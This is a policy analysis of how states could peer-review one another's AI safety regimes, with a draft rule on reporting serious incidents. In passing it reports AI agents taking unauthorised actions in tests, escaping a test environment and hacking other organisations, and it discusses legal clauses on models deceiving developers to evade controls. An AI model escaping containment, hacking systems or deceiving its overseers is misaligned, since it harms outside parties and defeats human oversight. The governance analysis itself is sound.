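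The report discusses severe risks, but its criteria mostly leave them out. It has a category for catastrophic and existential risks, including loss of control, deception and self-replication, and links it to five of its 22 indicators. One of the five, on deployment controls, is among the two weakest of all 22. The facts underlying the indicators rarely specify a danger. For example, published red-team results count regardless of whether the testers looked for help with nerve agents or for rude replies. The report also leaves out military uses of AI.

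### Does the right addressee make up for thin content?

The six tests give the following results:

| Test | Council of Europe convention | OECD AI Principles | UNESCO Recommendation | World Internet Conference criteria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addressee | States | States on policy, developers and operators on safety | Mainly states | States, but companies' actions also count |
| Checkability | Poor, since guidance may satisfy a duty | Poor | Poor, though the readiness questions are more precise | Good on whether a document or action exists |
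| Coverage | Independent oversight, and severe risks only by way of human rights | Little on regulators or severe risks | Wide on ethics, little on frontier models | Most parts of a regime, few specific dangers |
| Results | Respect for human rights, in general terms | Broad aims | Broad aims | Official action, but not its effects |
| Acceptance | 21 signatories and one ratification, without China | Very wide, for modest recommendations | Very wide, but the United States is leaving | None by states |
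| Upkeep | A Conference of the Parties that does not yet exist | The OECD | UNESCO | The Conference, which plans annual reports |

A developer could release a model that gives novices real help in growing a dangerous pathogen, in a country where no official had tested the model or had the power to stop it. That country might still satisfy much of the convention by having an independent body oversee AI in welfare and policing. It could follow the OECD's recommendations by investing in research and skills, and complete UNESCO's assessment with credit for its ethics strategy. If its institutes had published red-team results and system evaluations on other subjects, the World Internet Conference could give it an A for testing. It would do worse on deployment controls, but those criteria would not direct a reviewer to the pathogen either.

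Addressing states therefore does not make up for a text's missing content. A text with the right content but the wrong addressee is easier to fix, because conversion can change who bears a duty but cannot derive a rule about biological risks from "adequate transparency and oversight requirements".

The convention's preamble allows for further instruments on specific issues, and its parties could in theory add one on severe risks. They would first have to bring the convention into force, and the new instrument would probably have the same exclusions for defence and national security. A drafter who needs a standard sooner could borrow Article 26, on an independent overseer with enough powers and staff, and the World Internet Conference's method of basing a tier on documented facts.

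## Reviewing states without an agreed standard

None of the existing texts on AI is ready to serve as a reference standard. Governments could still decide to review one another's regimes now and settle the standard later, or never. The argument against doing so has four premises:

1. The findings of a peer review have to be comparable, or nobody can tell whether a state is doing better or worse than others.
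2. Findings are comparable only if reviewers apply the same criteria to every state.
3. Without common criteria, reviewers will judge a country by their own country's law, or the country will choose the measure itself.
4. Findings reached in either way carry little weight.

If all four are true, peer review needs an agreed standard. But states already run several reviews whose standards are loose or vary by country, and these reviews achieve something.

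### OECD country reviews

The OECD's economic surveys have no list of criteria that a country can meet or fail. Instead, examiners compare a government's policies with broad principles of economic policy and with what has worked in other member countries.

An economic survey can provide advice without an agreed standard. A finance minister who wants to reduce youth unemployment needs a good diagnosis of the country's own labour market, and it hardly matters whether that diagnosis is comparable with another country's. But the survey cannot show that a country has met its obligations or done better than its neighbour.

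The OECD wants reviews of aid donors to combine learning with accountability, and every member of its aid committee must undergo reviews and help review other members. These are the reviews with a written analytical framework, which makes sense because donors who have to account to one another would want the criteria in writing.

OECD members also agree on most of their economic aims, such as growth, jobs and stable prices, so an examiner can recommend a different policy without first persuading the government that unemployment is a problem. Governments have no such agreement about severe risks from AI. If reviewers advised a sceptical government to test models before release, it could reply that it does not have the problem the tests are meant to address.

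### The Universal Periodic Review

In the Universal Periodic Review, the UN's member states examine one another's human rights records. The rules are in the UN Human Rights Council's *Report to the General Assembly on the Fifth Session of the Council* (2007). Reviewers use the UN Charter, the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, the human rights treaties the state under review has joined, and its voluntary pledges, including any it made when standing for election to the Council. They also take account of the law of armed conflict where it applies.

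Every state is reviewed against the same Charter and Declaration, but the treaties and pledges vary by state. Reviewers have less to hold a state to if it has joined few treaties and promised little.

Some governments saw this problem when they negotiated the rules. Shah and Sivakumaran report in *The Use of International Human Rights Law in the Universal Periodic Review* that Guatemala objected to using election pledges because not every state stands for election to the Council. The other states dismissed the objection without discussing it. Liechtenstein supported including the Declaration because reviewers could then raise the full range of rights, even if a state had joined few treaties. The Declaration partly makes up for the lack of a common standard, although it is short, general and not legally binding. Only one state worried that its provisions were too general for a review.

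In practice, reviewers went beyond the agreed list. Shah and Sivakumaran analysed all 57,685 recommendations from the first two cycles, about 150 per state per cycle. When states cited international legal material, they also drew on refugee law, labour law and international criminal law. They often referred to human rights "standards" or "obligations" without saying which ones. A government that receives such a recommendation may not know what would satisfy it.

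The state under review then decides which recommendations to support. The final report marks those as supported and only notes the others, along with the state's comments. Later reviews focus partly on whether the state has done what it agreed to do, so a government can make its next review easier by supporting only undemanding recommendations.

The review reaches every UN member, including states that would never volunteer, and makes each government respond to criticism in public. But it cannot establish that one state protects human rights better than another. If a state rejects a recommendation, the report shows only that another state made it, not that the states jointly found a failing.

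### National climate pledges

Under the Paris Agreement, each country sets its own climate target. Experts review the country's reports on its emissions and progress, and other governments can then question it. The rules for this process, which governments adopted in 2018 under the UNFCCC (the UN's climate convention), set a common standard for reporting but not for how much each country should do.

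The experts check whether a report follows the reporting rules and consider whether the country is achieving its target. They are not allowed to make "political judgments", assess whether the target or the country's domestic action is adequate, or question a developing country's decision to use the flexibility the rules allow it.

The experts can be quite precise about reporting. If a country has not followed a reporting provision worded with "shall", they make a recommendation, and for other reporting provisions they give an "encouragement". Each team has one lead reviewer from a developed country and one from a developing country, and all the lead reviewers meet every year to make the reviews more consistent.

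The experts cannot compare effort when each country sets its own target. Suppose one country promises to cut its emissions by 40% and manages 35%, while another promises 5% and manages 6%. The experts can conclude that only the second country met its target, but they cannot conclude that the first did more. Other governments may put written questions to either country, but a country can answer that a question is outside the scope of the exercise, and would probably do so if asked whether its target was too low.

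AI reviews that used this approach would have the same result. A government that promised to test one model a year, and did so, would look better than a government that promised to test every frontier model and missed one.

Even the reporting rules need updating. *Assessing the Mandate for MPG Review* (2026), by the American climate policy organisation C2ES, recommends that governments use the next revision of the rules to remove ambiguities and make the process more consistent. It notes that governments have made many relevant decisions since 2018.

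### Which premises hold

Whether findings have to be comparable depends on what governments want from a review. A government that wants advice can do without comparison, as the OECD's economic surveys show. But most proposed reviews of AI safety regimes are meant to assure states that others are controlling dangerous models. A model stolen in one country can cause harm in another. A government that tightens its own rules will also want to know whether its competitors have done the same, which requires comparable findings.

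Comparing countries requires common criteria, although these need not cover everything, as the Paris rules show. In theory, one small team could review every country by the same unwritten criteria. Its findings might be consistent until its members left, but governments would not know in advance what the team expected of them.

The evidence on whether reviewers fall back on their own country's law is mixed. In the Universal Periodic Review, states drew on plenty of outside material but largely ignored regional human rights treaties. European governments, for example, don't seem to have openly judged countries outside Europe by European treaties. Shah and Sivakumaran studied only the wording of recommendations, so a state's own law may still have influenced which subjects it raised.

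Reviewers of AI regimes would probably rely more on their own law, because they have far fewer international texts to draw on. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) describes a difference between the EU and South Korea that could cause trouble. The EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its developer used more than 10^25 floating-point operations to train it. South Korea sets its threshold ten times higher, and a model must also be state of the art and meet a test of severity. A developer that used 5 × 10^25 operations would therefore have extra duties in the EU but fall outside South Korea's class. European reviewers might record this as a gap in South Korea's regime, while South Korean reviewers might consider the EU's extra duties unnecessary.

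Without an agreed standard, a state can easily dismiss a finding based on a foreign law, but it will find it hard to dismiss a finding that it broke its own promise, because it chose that measure itself. However, it may have promised very little. Reviewers can therefore give advice and hold a government to its word, but they cannot give other governments much assurance.

### The EU and Japan under two standards

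Schwab and colleagues mapped the rules on general-purpose AI in 19 countries and the EU, none of which hosts a frontier developer. They looked for provisions in four areas: assessing systemic risk, evaluating models and verifying claims about them, prohibiting certain uses or capabilities and monitoring for breaches, and reporting serious incidents. They found 382 provisions up to July 2026, of which only 85 (22%) were in binding law.

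The EU has binding rules in all four areas. Japan has 25 provisions across the same four areas, but the mapping records none of them as binding, although Japan's AI Promotion Act is a statute. Comparing the two is a good test of how much a verdict depends on the standard.

| What the standard asks for | EU | Japan |
|---|---|---|
| Binding law in each area | Meets it in 4 of 4 | Meets it in 0 of 4 |
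| Some official provision in each area | Meets it in 4 of 4 | Meets it in 4 of 4 |

Reviewers would reach different conclusions about Japan from the same facts, depending on the standard they used. Japan fails completely against a standard that requires binding law, and reviewers would advise it to legislate. If the standard requires only coverage, Japan does as well as the EU, and reviewers would have nothing to recommend.

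A standard limited to binding law would leave out the pressure on companies in Japan to follow government guidance. A Japanese expert told Schwab and colleagues that companies understand guidance from a ministry to mean "obey". Japan's 2026 guideline on government purchases of generative AI requires checks before release and again after a major model update, and a company that hopes to sell to the government has a strong reason to follow it. But the claim about ministry guidance is one expert's account, and the mapping did not cover whether companies comply.

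The coverage standard, by contrast, is too generous. Japan has two provisions on reporting serious incidents, one for public bodies and one for companies that supply them. A developer that does not supply public bodies has no duty to report under either, yet Japan would pass in this area. Schwab and colleagues found no binding duty in force outside the EU for developers to report serious AI incidents.

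A standard that asks for binding law also has to specify whom the law should bind. South Korea's AI law places a duty on the developer of a general-purpose model, while none of the United Kingdom's binding provisions does. A simple count would still favour the UK, which has 12 binding provisions to South Korea's eight.

Even the choice of the four areas favours some countries. Schwab and colleagues built their framework partly from the EU's AI Act, and they acknowledge that this helps explain why the EU covers the framework so completely. Japanese researchers might have made government purchasing a separate area. When governments agree on a standard, they can at least argue about such choices before anyone applies them.

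### The case for reviewing first

Some people would accept all this and still not want a standard yet. They could argue that governments don't know enough to write a good one, and that a bad one would be hard to remove.

Much of the law in the mapping dates from 2023 to 2026, when governments had no settled view of what they were regulating and models were considerably less capable than today's. If negotiators wrote a standard now, they would draw on that law. Governments would then pass statutes, set up offices and train staff to meet it. A government that had done well under that standard would have a strong reason to oppose a better one.

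A standard based on current practice would also leave out whatever no country has thought of. For example, in all 20 jurisdictions, each duty to report incidents concerns only what one company or public body controls. Nobody has the job of combining the reports, so if the same minor failure appeared in five companies' models, no authority would be responsible for noticing the pattern.

It is also unclear which existing rules are best. Under the EU's code of practice, a developer judges whether a near miss is significant enough to report to the AI Office. Under South Korea's voluntary guidelines, financial companies should report as soon as they think an AI incident that could threaten the financial system may occur. The South Korean approach might give the supervisor earlier warning, or it might overwhelm the supervisor with false alarms. Reviewers who visited both jurisdictions could find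 out. If a standard had already adopted the EU's approach, they might only record that South Korea did not comply.

New evidence can also change what a standard should cover. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute and two frontier developers reported that AI agents had taken unauthorised actions against real systems and people during tests. The Institute counted 19 such events in ten test runs. A standard finished that June might well have treated testing purely as a safeguard and included little on its dangers.

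Two scholars, Charles Sabel and Jonathan Zeitlin, have developed this kind of reasoning into a theory of how to govern under uncertainty, largely by studying the EU. They call it experimentalist governance, and it works as a cycle:

1. Governments agree on broad goals and provisional ways to measure progress.
2. National authorities pursue the goals in their own way.
3. In return for this freedom, they report their results and compare them in peer review.
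4. Governments revise the goals, the measures and the procedures in light of what they have learned.

EU water policy is one of their examples. A 2000 law requires member states to aim for "good status" in their rivers and lakes. A healthy mountain stream has little in common with a healthy lowland river, so nobody could write one simple test for both. National experts compared their methods until "good" meant roughly the same in different countries. Governments could do something similar with AI. They could agree that developers should find dangerous capabilities before release, try different ways to ensure this, and write detailed criteria after comparing the results.

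Sabel and Zeitlin expect this approach to suit situations where nobody knows the solution in advance and no participant can impose one. AI clearly meets the first condition. It meets the second less well, because the United States and China cannot dictate rules to each other but could ignore what smaller states learn.

The theory is a strong objection to a detailed or permanent standard but a weak one to having a standard at all, because the cycle begins with goals and measures that governments have agreed on. If one government wanted to prevent catastrophes and another wanted only to label AI-generated images, their officials could compare their regimes for years without learning which worked better.

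### How far the FATF's history answers the objection

The FATF started with a short text on drug money that gave countries a lot of discretion, and it has rewritten that text several times since. Its members therefore had an agreed standard early and could still change it.

This answer has limits. The FATF took 12 years to agree on a common methodology and 23 years to start rating effectiveness separately, while AI companies release new models every few months. Its founders also agreed that money laundering was a problem, which made it easier to correct the details later. The FATF is well known partly because it succeeded, so there may be lesser-known bodies that adopted poor standards early and never recovered.

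Until they had a common methodology, FATF assessors had to work out much of the detail for themselves. Later drafters presumably learned from the assessors' experience. The FATF's example shows that reviews can start with a short text, but not that governments will correct its mistakes in time.

### What fills the gap

Until governments agree on a standard, others will judge national AI regimes by their own measures. Private organisations can do this fastest because they need nobody's consent, but their measures need close scrutiny. Schwab and colleagues note that the Stanford AI Index, a widely cited annual report, tracks AI bills passed in G20 countries only, which leaves out nine of the 20 jurisdictions they cover. Counting bills also favours parliaments that pass many of them, regardless of quality. Broader efforts, such as the World Internet Conference's assessment of 24 countries, rely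 on public documents. A government that dislikes its result can usually find another index on which it scores better.

Powerful jurisdictions can also influence AI elsewhere through their own laws. LawAI's *International AI Institutions*, a review of AI governance proposals, gives export controls on AI chips as a direct example. An indirect example is the "Brussels effect", in which companies follow EU rules worldwide because it is cheaper than running two systems. People have suggested similar effects for California and Beijing.

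It is unclear how well the Brussels effect will work for AI, and Schwab and colleagues describe two opposing arguments. The first is that an AI company can sell the same model everywhere and provide the extra documents only in Europe, whereas companies that rebuilt their systems to comply with EU data-protection law had little reason to maintain weaker ones elsewhere. The second is that the safety measures in the EU's code of practice apply to the model itself, and a separate model for each market would be expensive. For severe risks, the second argument seems stronger where the developer trains a safeguard into the model. It is weaker for an external filter, which a company could switch off outside Europe, and for incident reports, which go to the AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities in the EU.

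Reviewers would need an agreed rule on whether a country gets credit for protection that another government provides. In Switzerland, for example, the mapping found only one relevant instrument, and an expert attributed this to the country's reliance on the reach of the EU's AI Act. Swiss users may well benefit from that law, but Swiss officials did not write it and cannot enforce it.

Finally, governments can set conditions for access to their markets. Under its purchasing guideline, Japan asks suppliers for evidence regardless of where they built their models. If several large economies asked for the same evidence, developers would have good reason to produce it. None of the purchasing rules in the mapping favours domestic suppliers, but governments could easily use safety conditions to do so. In aviation, the United States can partly defend itself against a charge of protectionism because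 it assesses other countries against standards that they accepted through ICAO. A government that shut out foreign AI products under rules it had written alone would find it much harder to show that safety was the reason.

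## Building a reference standard from existing texts

Governments could build a standard from the useful parts of texts they already know, turning them into duties on states and adding what is missing. Serious-incident reporting is a good part to try first, because most of the texts touch on it and recent events show what a rule would need to cover. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped their test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI software. Anthropic and Meta also revealed that their models had hacked other organisations during tests, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*.

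### Incident reporting in four texts

The Hiroshima code, the Seoul commitments and the EU code of practice predate these hacks. Governments and companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security after the hacks, on 9 November 2026, at a meeting that President Emmanuel Macron hosted.

| Text | Who should report | To whom | Which events | How fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hiroshima code | Developers of advanced AI | Nobody in particular | Incidents, undefined | No deadline |
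| Seoul commitments | Nobody | – | – | – |
| EU code | Developers that sign it | The AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Serious incidents, including model theft | Two to 15 days |
| Paris Call | Companies and governments | One another | Serious cyber and control incidents, and warning signs | "Timely" |

The EU code is the most precise of the four, but the Paris Call has a better list of events. Its signatories want to classify incidents in the same way and share information on serious "AI control incidents" and "other material precursor signals of serious harm" (Government of the Netherlands, *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security*, 2026). A model that escaped its developer's control would therefore be covered even if it had not yet harmed anyone.

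However, the signatories only "recognize the value" of doing this and will explore whether a cooperation mechanism would help. The governments among them promised more firmly to offer whistleblowers confidential channels. These channels matter because a developer may prefer not to report its own mistakes.

The Seoul commitments contain little on incidents beyond a general aim of sharing information, but their risk thresholds could serve as a trigger for reporting. If a company's tests show that a model has crossed a threshold, the national authority should probably hear about it before anything goes wrong.

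### A draft requirement

The following draft combines these elements. It is only an illustration, and no government has proposed it.

> The state should require frontier developers to report serious incidents quickly to a national authority, and should ensure that the authority uses the reports to limit harm. A serious incident is an event in which a frontier model contributes to a death, to serious damage to health, property or critical infrastructure, or to a serious breach of computer security. An event is also a serious incident if a frontier model gets past its developer's restrictions and affects outside people or systems. Both kinds count during testing, in internal use and after release.

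Reviewers would apply four criteria:

1. **Duty.** An enforceable rule requires every frontier developer to report serious incidents to a named authority.
2. **Deadline.** The developer must send a first report within two days if the incident disrupts critical infrastructure or the model is still out of control, and within 15 days otherwise.
3. **Powers.** The authority can obtain the developer's records, order it to contain the incident, and impose penalties suited to both small and serious failures.
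4. **Warning.** The authority has a legal basis and a working channel for warning other states that the incident may affect.

The outcome measure is the share of serious incidents from the past two years that developers reported to the authority on time. Reviewers would compile their own list of incidents from company disclosures, public databases, cybersecurity agencies and interviews.

The first criterion turns action 4 of the Hiroshima code into a duty on the state. The deadlines follow the EU code, and the part of the definition about models that get past their restrictions follows the Paris Call. Governments would have to agree on the powers and the warning channel themselves, because none of the four texts contains them in usable form.

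The draft leaves out near misses. Authorities could learn a lot from them, but two review teams might not agree on what had almost happened. Governments could later add a few well-defined cases, such as a test result above a Seoul-style threshold.

### The EU and California under the draft

The EU and California both have binding rules on reporting AI incidents. Under Article 55 of the AI Act, providers of the most capable general-purpose models must report serious incidents "without undue delay". California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, developers have 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police.

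| Criterion | EU | California |
|---|---|---|
| Duty | Met for models on the EU market, less clear for unreleased ones | Partly met, because the definition leaves out many incidents |
| Deadline | Disputed, because the fixed deadlines are in a voluntary code | Partly met, because the shorter deadline applies only when lives are at risk |
| Powers | Met | Disputed, because the office that receives the reports cannot impose penalties |
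| Warning | Disputed, because there is no fixed channel to governments outside the EU | Disputed, because foreign relations are a federal matter |

A strict team assessing the EU's reporting deadlines would apply the FATF's rule that voluntary codes do not count towards technical compliance. It would then find that every developer has only a vague duty to report without undue delay. A more lenient team could reply that the Commission relies on the code when it supervises the companies that signed it, so the deadlines have real force for most leading Western developers. Both teams would agree that Meta, which refused to sign, has no fixed deadline, but they would disagree about how much that matters.

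California's definition would cause a different argument, because it counts loss of control over a model, or theft of one, only if it causes death or bodily injury. A hack like the one on Hugging Face might therefore qualify only under another part of the law. One such part covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The law defines a catastrophe as an event such as the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage.

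One team could argue that agents have got around their developer's controls if they leave a test environment without permission. Another could find no deception, or no sign that a catastrophe had become more likely. The draft avoids this dispute because the hack plainly meets its definition, whatever methods the agents used. Both teams would record a gap in California's law, though they might still disagree about whether it is minor or major.

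A less important gap is that the state's attorney general can seek penalties from large developers, which the law defines partly by revenue, but not from smaller ones that build frontier models. A reviewer might reasonably ignore this gap if no small company in California builds such a model.

The standard could settle some of these disputes by stating that a voluntary code counts only for the companies that have signed it, and that a federal country may meet the fourth criterion through its national government. Reviewers would still have to judge how much weight to give a gap, as FATF reviewers do.

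Scores on the outcome measure can also be misleading. Suppose reviewers identify ten serious incidents in one country, and the developers reported six of them on time. In another country, reviewers identify two, and the developers reported both on time. The second country scores 100% and the first 60%, but the second may have fewer journalists and researchers looking for incidents. Reviewers should therefore publish the list of incidents and their search methods with the score, and read the authority's files on each case.

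### The Call for Control

Two declarations from the autumn of 2026 suggest that some governments want common standards of this kind. On 21 September, during the UN General Assembly, Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*. The next day, The Straits Times listed 20 states and the EU as endorsers, including Germany, Canada, Australia, Singapore, Kenya and South Africa.

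The leaders want companies to test every frontier model before deployment and to give independent evaluators enough access to judge the risks. They also want governments to coordinate their standards and share methods for reporting serious incidents. The leaders ask UN members "to build on existing international mechanisms and explore creating an international institution". The institution would set standards, enable verification and bring states together when AI systems cross certain capability thresholds.

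Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) reports that the initiative isn't binding, creates no agency or testing regime, and doesn't specify the thresholds. The United States, China, Britain and France did not endorse it. The reference standard would have to come from an institution that some UN members have so far agreed only to consider, and that many others have not agreed to consider.

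### The Paris Call

France then organised its own declaration, the Paris Call. Its signatories promised to agree on a shared way to test frontier models and manage their risks, based on existing frameworks. They will develop common technical standards and publish non-sensitive test results in a standard format in a shared public repository.

One of the signatories' commitments, to ensure compliance with "rigorous safety standards established or recognized by competent national authorities", comes close to a duty that reviewers could examine. A government can hardly keep this commitment unless it has a competent authority and has chosen some standards. But the commitment applies to governments and companies together, so a government could argue that complying was the companies' job.

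Sources disagree on who signed the declaration. Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six states: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. The Dutch government's page adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. Those nine are the same states whose leaders took part, according to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026). However, elbalad.news' *رئيسة وزراء اليابان تدعو إلى تعاون دولي لمواجهة التحديات الأمنية للذكاء الاصطناعي* reported that Japan's chief cabinet secretary, Minoru Kihara, said his government had decided not to sign. The Dutch page therefore probably lists participants, and six is the safer count. The declaration remains open to others.

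The published texts also differ. In the French and Dutch versions, the participants agreed that results were urgently needed in "transparency, incident reporting, risk management and verification". The Canadian version omits verification, which matters most to a peer reviewer. If states adopted a reference standard this way, a review could begin with a dispute over which text they had adopted.

Ten companies signed, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Google and Meta did not, and neither did the US government, although Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the meeting. Reviewers could therefore examine all six signatory states without learning how any US authority supervises OpenAI.

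The Centre pour la Sécurité de l'IA (CeSIA), the French group whose staff compared the OECD questionnaire with EU law, said the Paris Call lacks enforcement power. Stanciuc (2026) noted in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* that the signatories had set no shared risk limits. Florian Martin-Bariteau, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, told Global News that he had no objection to the contents, but that they would never work without regulators to follow them up. The French presidency's announcement contained no timetable or sanctions, according to Libnanews (2026).

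For peer review, the lack of sanctions is the least serious of these faults, since most reviews have none. The lack of shared risk limits matters more, because reviewers would have to use each country's own. Martin-Bariteau also makes a good point about follow-up. Neither the Paris Call nor the Call for Control provides criteria for judging a state, a procedure for reviewing one, or a body to update the text.

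### Five possible owners

Some organisation would have to write and revise the criteria. The main candidates differ in who belongs to them and what they can produce.

| Candidate | Members | What it can draft |
|---|---|---|
| OECD | 38 states, without China or India | Recommendations, binding decisions and review methods |
| International Network | Government AI institutes and offices, with the US, EU, UK and Japan among the founders, but not China or India | Shared methods for testing models |
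| UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance | Open to all UN members | A summary by its co-chairs, not a negotiated standard |
| World AI Cooperation Organization | States that join an organisation China proposed | Little record so far, since it dates only from July 2026 |
| G20 | 19 countries, the EU and the African Union | Leaders' declarations, and requests for others to draft |

The OECD is the best equipped because it has staff who run peer reviews, and its common framework for incident reports already lists what a report should contain. But it would have to win over governments that had no say in its decisions. The Trump administration has also recently pulled back from the OECD, according to Atlantic Council's *Allies and partners*.

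The International Network could decide what counts as a control incident and how to test for dangerous capabilities. The Paris signatories want it to help make test methods and results comparable. The Network could not easily write duties for governments, because its members are mostly technical bodies. Their budgets also vary. Britain's AI Security Institute has about eight times the budget of its American counterpart, which receives roughly $10 million a year according to the Associated Press's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026).

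The UN Global Dialogue has the widest membership, and the UN has a scientific panel on AI that could supply evidence. But the Dialogue is a forum for discussing AI governance and has no mandate to adopt criteria. The World AI Cooperation Organization might produce texts China would accept, though the United States seems very unlikely to join.

*G7デジタル相会合、フロンティアAIの安全で議長声明 専門ハイレベルグループ設置も選択肢* (春夏冬, 2026) reports that the chair's statement from an October meeting of G7 digital ministers listed creating another body, a specialist high-level group on frontier AI, as one option.

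### Britain's plan for the G20

Britain will hold the presidency of the G20 in 2027. The group's other members include the United States, China, India, Japan and the EU. Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants the members to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI at the leaders' summit. The summit is on 27–28 November, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*.

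10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* sets out four guardrails. People should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in. Developers should be open about risks and "quick to report incidents". Independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks. The public should benefit from AI, and bad actors should not be able to get hold of it. The AI Security Institute is to publish details of new international standards before the G20 meets in Miami in December.

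Britain would do badly under the draft requirement, because it has no law that obliges frontier developers to report incidents. The government is seeking international agreement before it introduces its own dedicated law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). It therefore has a reason to want a standard quickly, so that the new law can follow that standard. Until then, other governments that Britain asks to legislate can easily reply that Britain has not done so itself.

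The G20 has no permanent secretariat, so another body would have to host a compact. The Global Forum on tax transparency, which the OECD hosts, is a useful precedent. In 2009, at the G20's urging, governments reorganised it so that countries outside the OECD could take part on an equal footing. Its members, now more than 170 including China, review one another against a common standard on exchanging tax information. In an AI version, the G20 could provide political backing, the OECD could provide staff, and the International Network could provide technical definitions. Any state that accepted a review could join.

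### What the main powers have endorsed

The table shows which texts six important jurisdictions have endorsed. For the Seoul summit, it uses the statement that ministers signed rather than the commitments that companies made.

| Text | US | China | EU | UK | Japan | India |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OECD AI Principles | Yes | G20 version | Yes | Yes | Yes | G20 version |
| Hiroshima Process | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Friends Group |
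| Seoul ministers' statement | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Council of Europe convention | Signed | No | Ratified | Signed | Signed | No |
| Call for Control, as of 22 September | No | No | Yes | No | No | No |
| Paris Call, November | No | No | No | Probably not | No | No |

All six powers have supported some version of the OECD Principles, the least demanding text in the table. China has endorsed none of the others. The two newest texts have the least support among these powers, although a government that has not signed may only be waiting.

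Older signatures are also a poor guide to what a government wants now. The Biden administration made all the American endorsements in the table except for the OECD Principles, which the United States endorsed during President Trump's first term.

Japan stayed out of Paris because, Kihara said, governments should not prejudge any particular approach at this stage. Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi told the Paris meeting that there could be various ways to make frontier AI safe, including different forms of oversight. She described the Hiroshima Process as the common foundation for AI governance, according to ASCII's *高市首相、フロンティアAIの「制御の喪失」リスクに言及 悪用だけでなく、人が止められなくなる危険性も* (2026). Japan would probably accept a converted Hiroshima code more readily than a new text, as long as the conversion did not require penalties.

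### American and Chinese positions

The US government's main statement on the subject is *America's AI Action Plan*, which the White House published in July 2025. It says that too many international bodies have promoted burdensome regulation and vague codes of conduct, and it urges American officials to counter Chinese influence in those bodies. Two months later, Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected any attempt by international bodies to assert centralised control over AI. In September 2026, Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president.

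China's government supports international rules but wants the UN to be the main forum. In its *Global AI Governance Initiative* of October 2023, it opposed "exclusive groups" that obstruct other countries' AI development and backed talks within the UN on an institution to govern AI. Its *Global AI Governance Action Plan* of July 2025 calls for creating a widely accepted safety framework, testing for AI risks, and sharing information about threats.

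The two governments disagree about who should write the rules, but their plans overlap a little on incidents. The American plan includes a section on building the federal government's capacity to respond to AI incidents, and the Chinese plan also covers emergency response. Neither government has promised to let foreign reviewers check how well it responds, and an American official could support better incident response while refusing any review. Still, a standard limited to incidents would cover something both governments already say they want at home.

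### A small group or a universal process

The FATF began as a small group, wrote its own standard and then pressed others to adopt it. Bahrain, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands and Norway, which endorsed the Call for Control and also signed in Paris, could form a similar core for AI safety. Adding France and the other endorsers of the Call would bring the group to 21 states and the EU. This group could draft a text quickly because its members already agree that frontier AI poses serious risks.

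The AI group would find it harder to press other countries than the FATF did. The FATF's members included the main financial centres, and a bank in a country that ignored the standard risked losing business with banks in those centres. The AI group would include neither the United States nor China, where most of the leading developers are based. Its best means of pressure is the EU's market. If the EU and other members accepted incident reports only from developers whose home authority passed a review, American companies might lobby their government to take part, but they might also lobby it to retaliate with tariffs.

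China opposes exclusive groups, so it would have reason to object to the standard and could respond by drafting a rival text in the World AI Cooperation Organization. Having two standards would be especially harmful for incident reporting. If one defined a serious incident by the damage done and the other by a model's behaviour, authorities using the second might have to report an escaped model that had caused no damage, while those using the first would not. A warning from one group of countries might then not reach the other.

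A universal process would avoid this split and give every country a say, including those that use frontier models but do not build them. But the US government has rejected centralised control by international bodies, and a text that nearly all UN members could accept would probably be about as demanding as the OECD Principles. Governments could spend years negotiating without producing a standard that reviewers could use.

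The G20 lies between the two. Britain's difficulty is that a compact needs both American and Chinese assent, according to enikos.gr's *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*, which recounts reporting by Politico. One senior figure familiar with the government's discussions told Politico that the approach would have to resemble the "coalition of the willing", the group of countries backing Ukraine. Those countries have worked on a post-war security plan for almost two years and have not yet produced one.

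Starting with a small group seems the better choice if the text is short, any state can join on the same terms, and the members accept reviews before pressing other states to do so. The group should consult China from the start, even if China stays out. It should avoid trade measures until it has shown that its criteria work, since an early threat would make the standard look like protectionism.

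The members could test a requirement like the one above in 2027 by reviewing two or three of their own. Canada and the Netherlands would make a useful pair because the EU's rules cover the Netherlands but not Canada. The reviewers would learn which definitions caused arguments and how long the work took, and Britain could present their findings to the G20 in Manchester.
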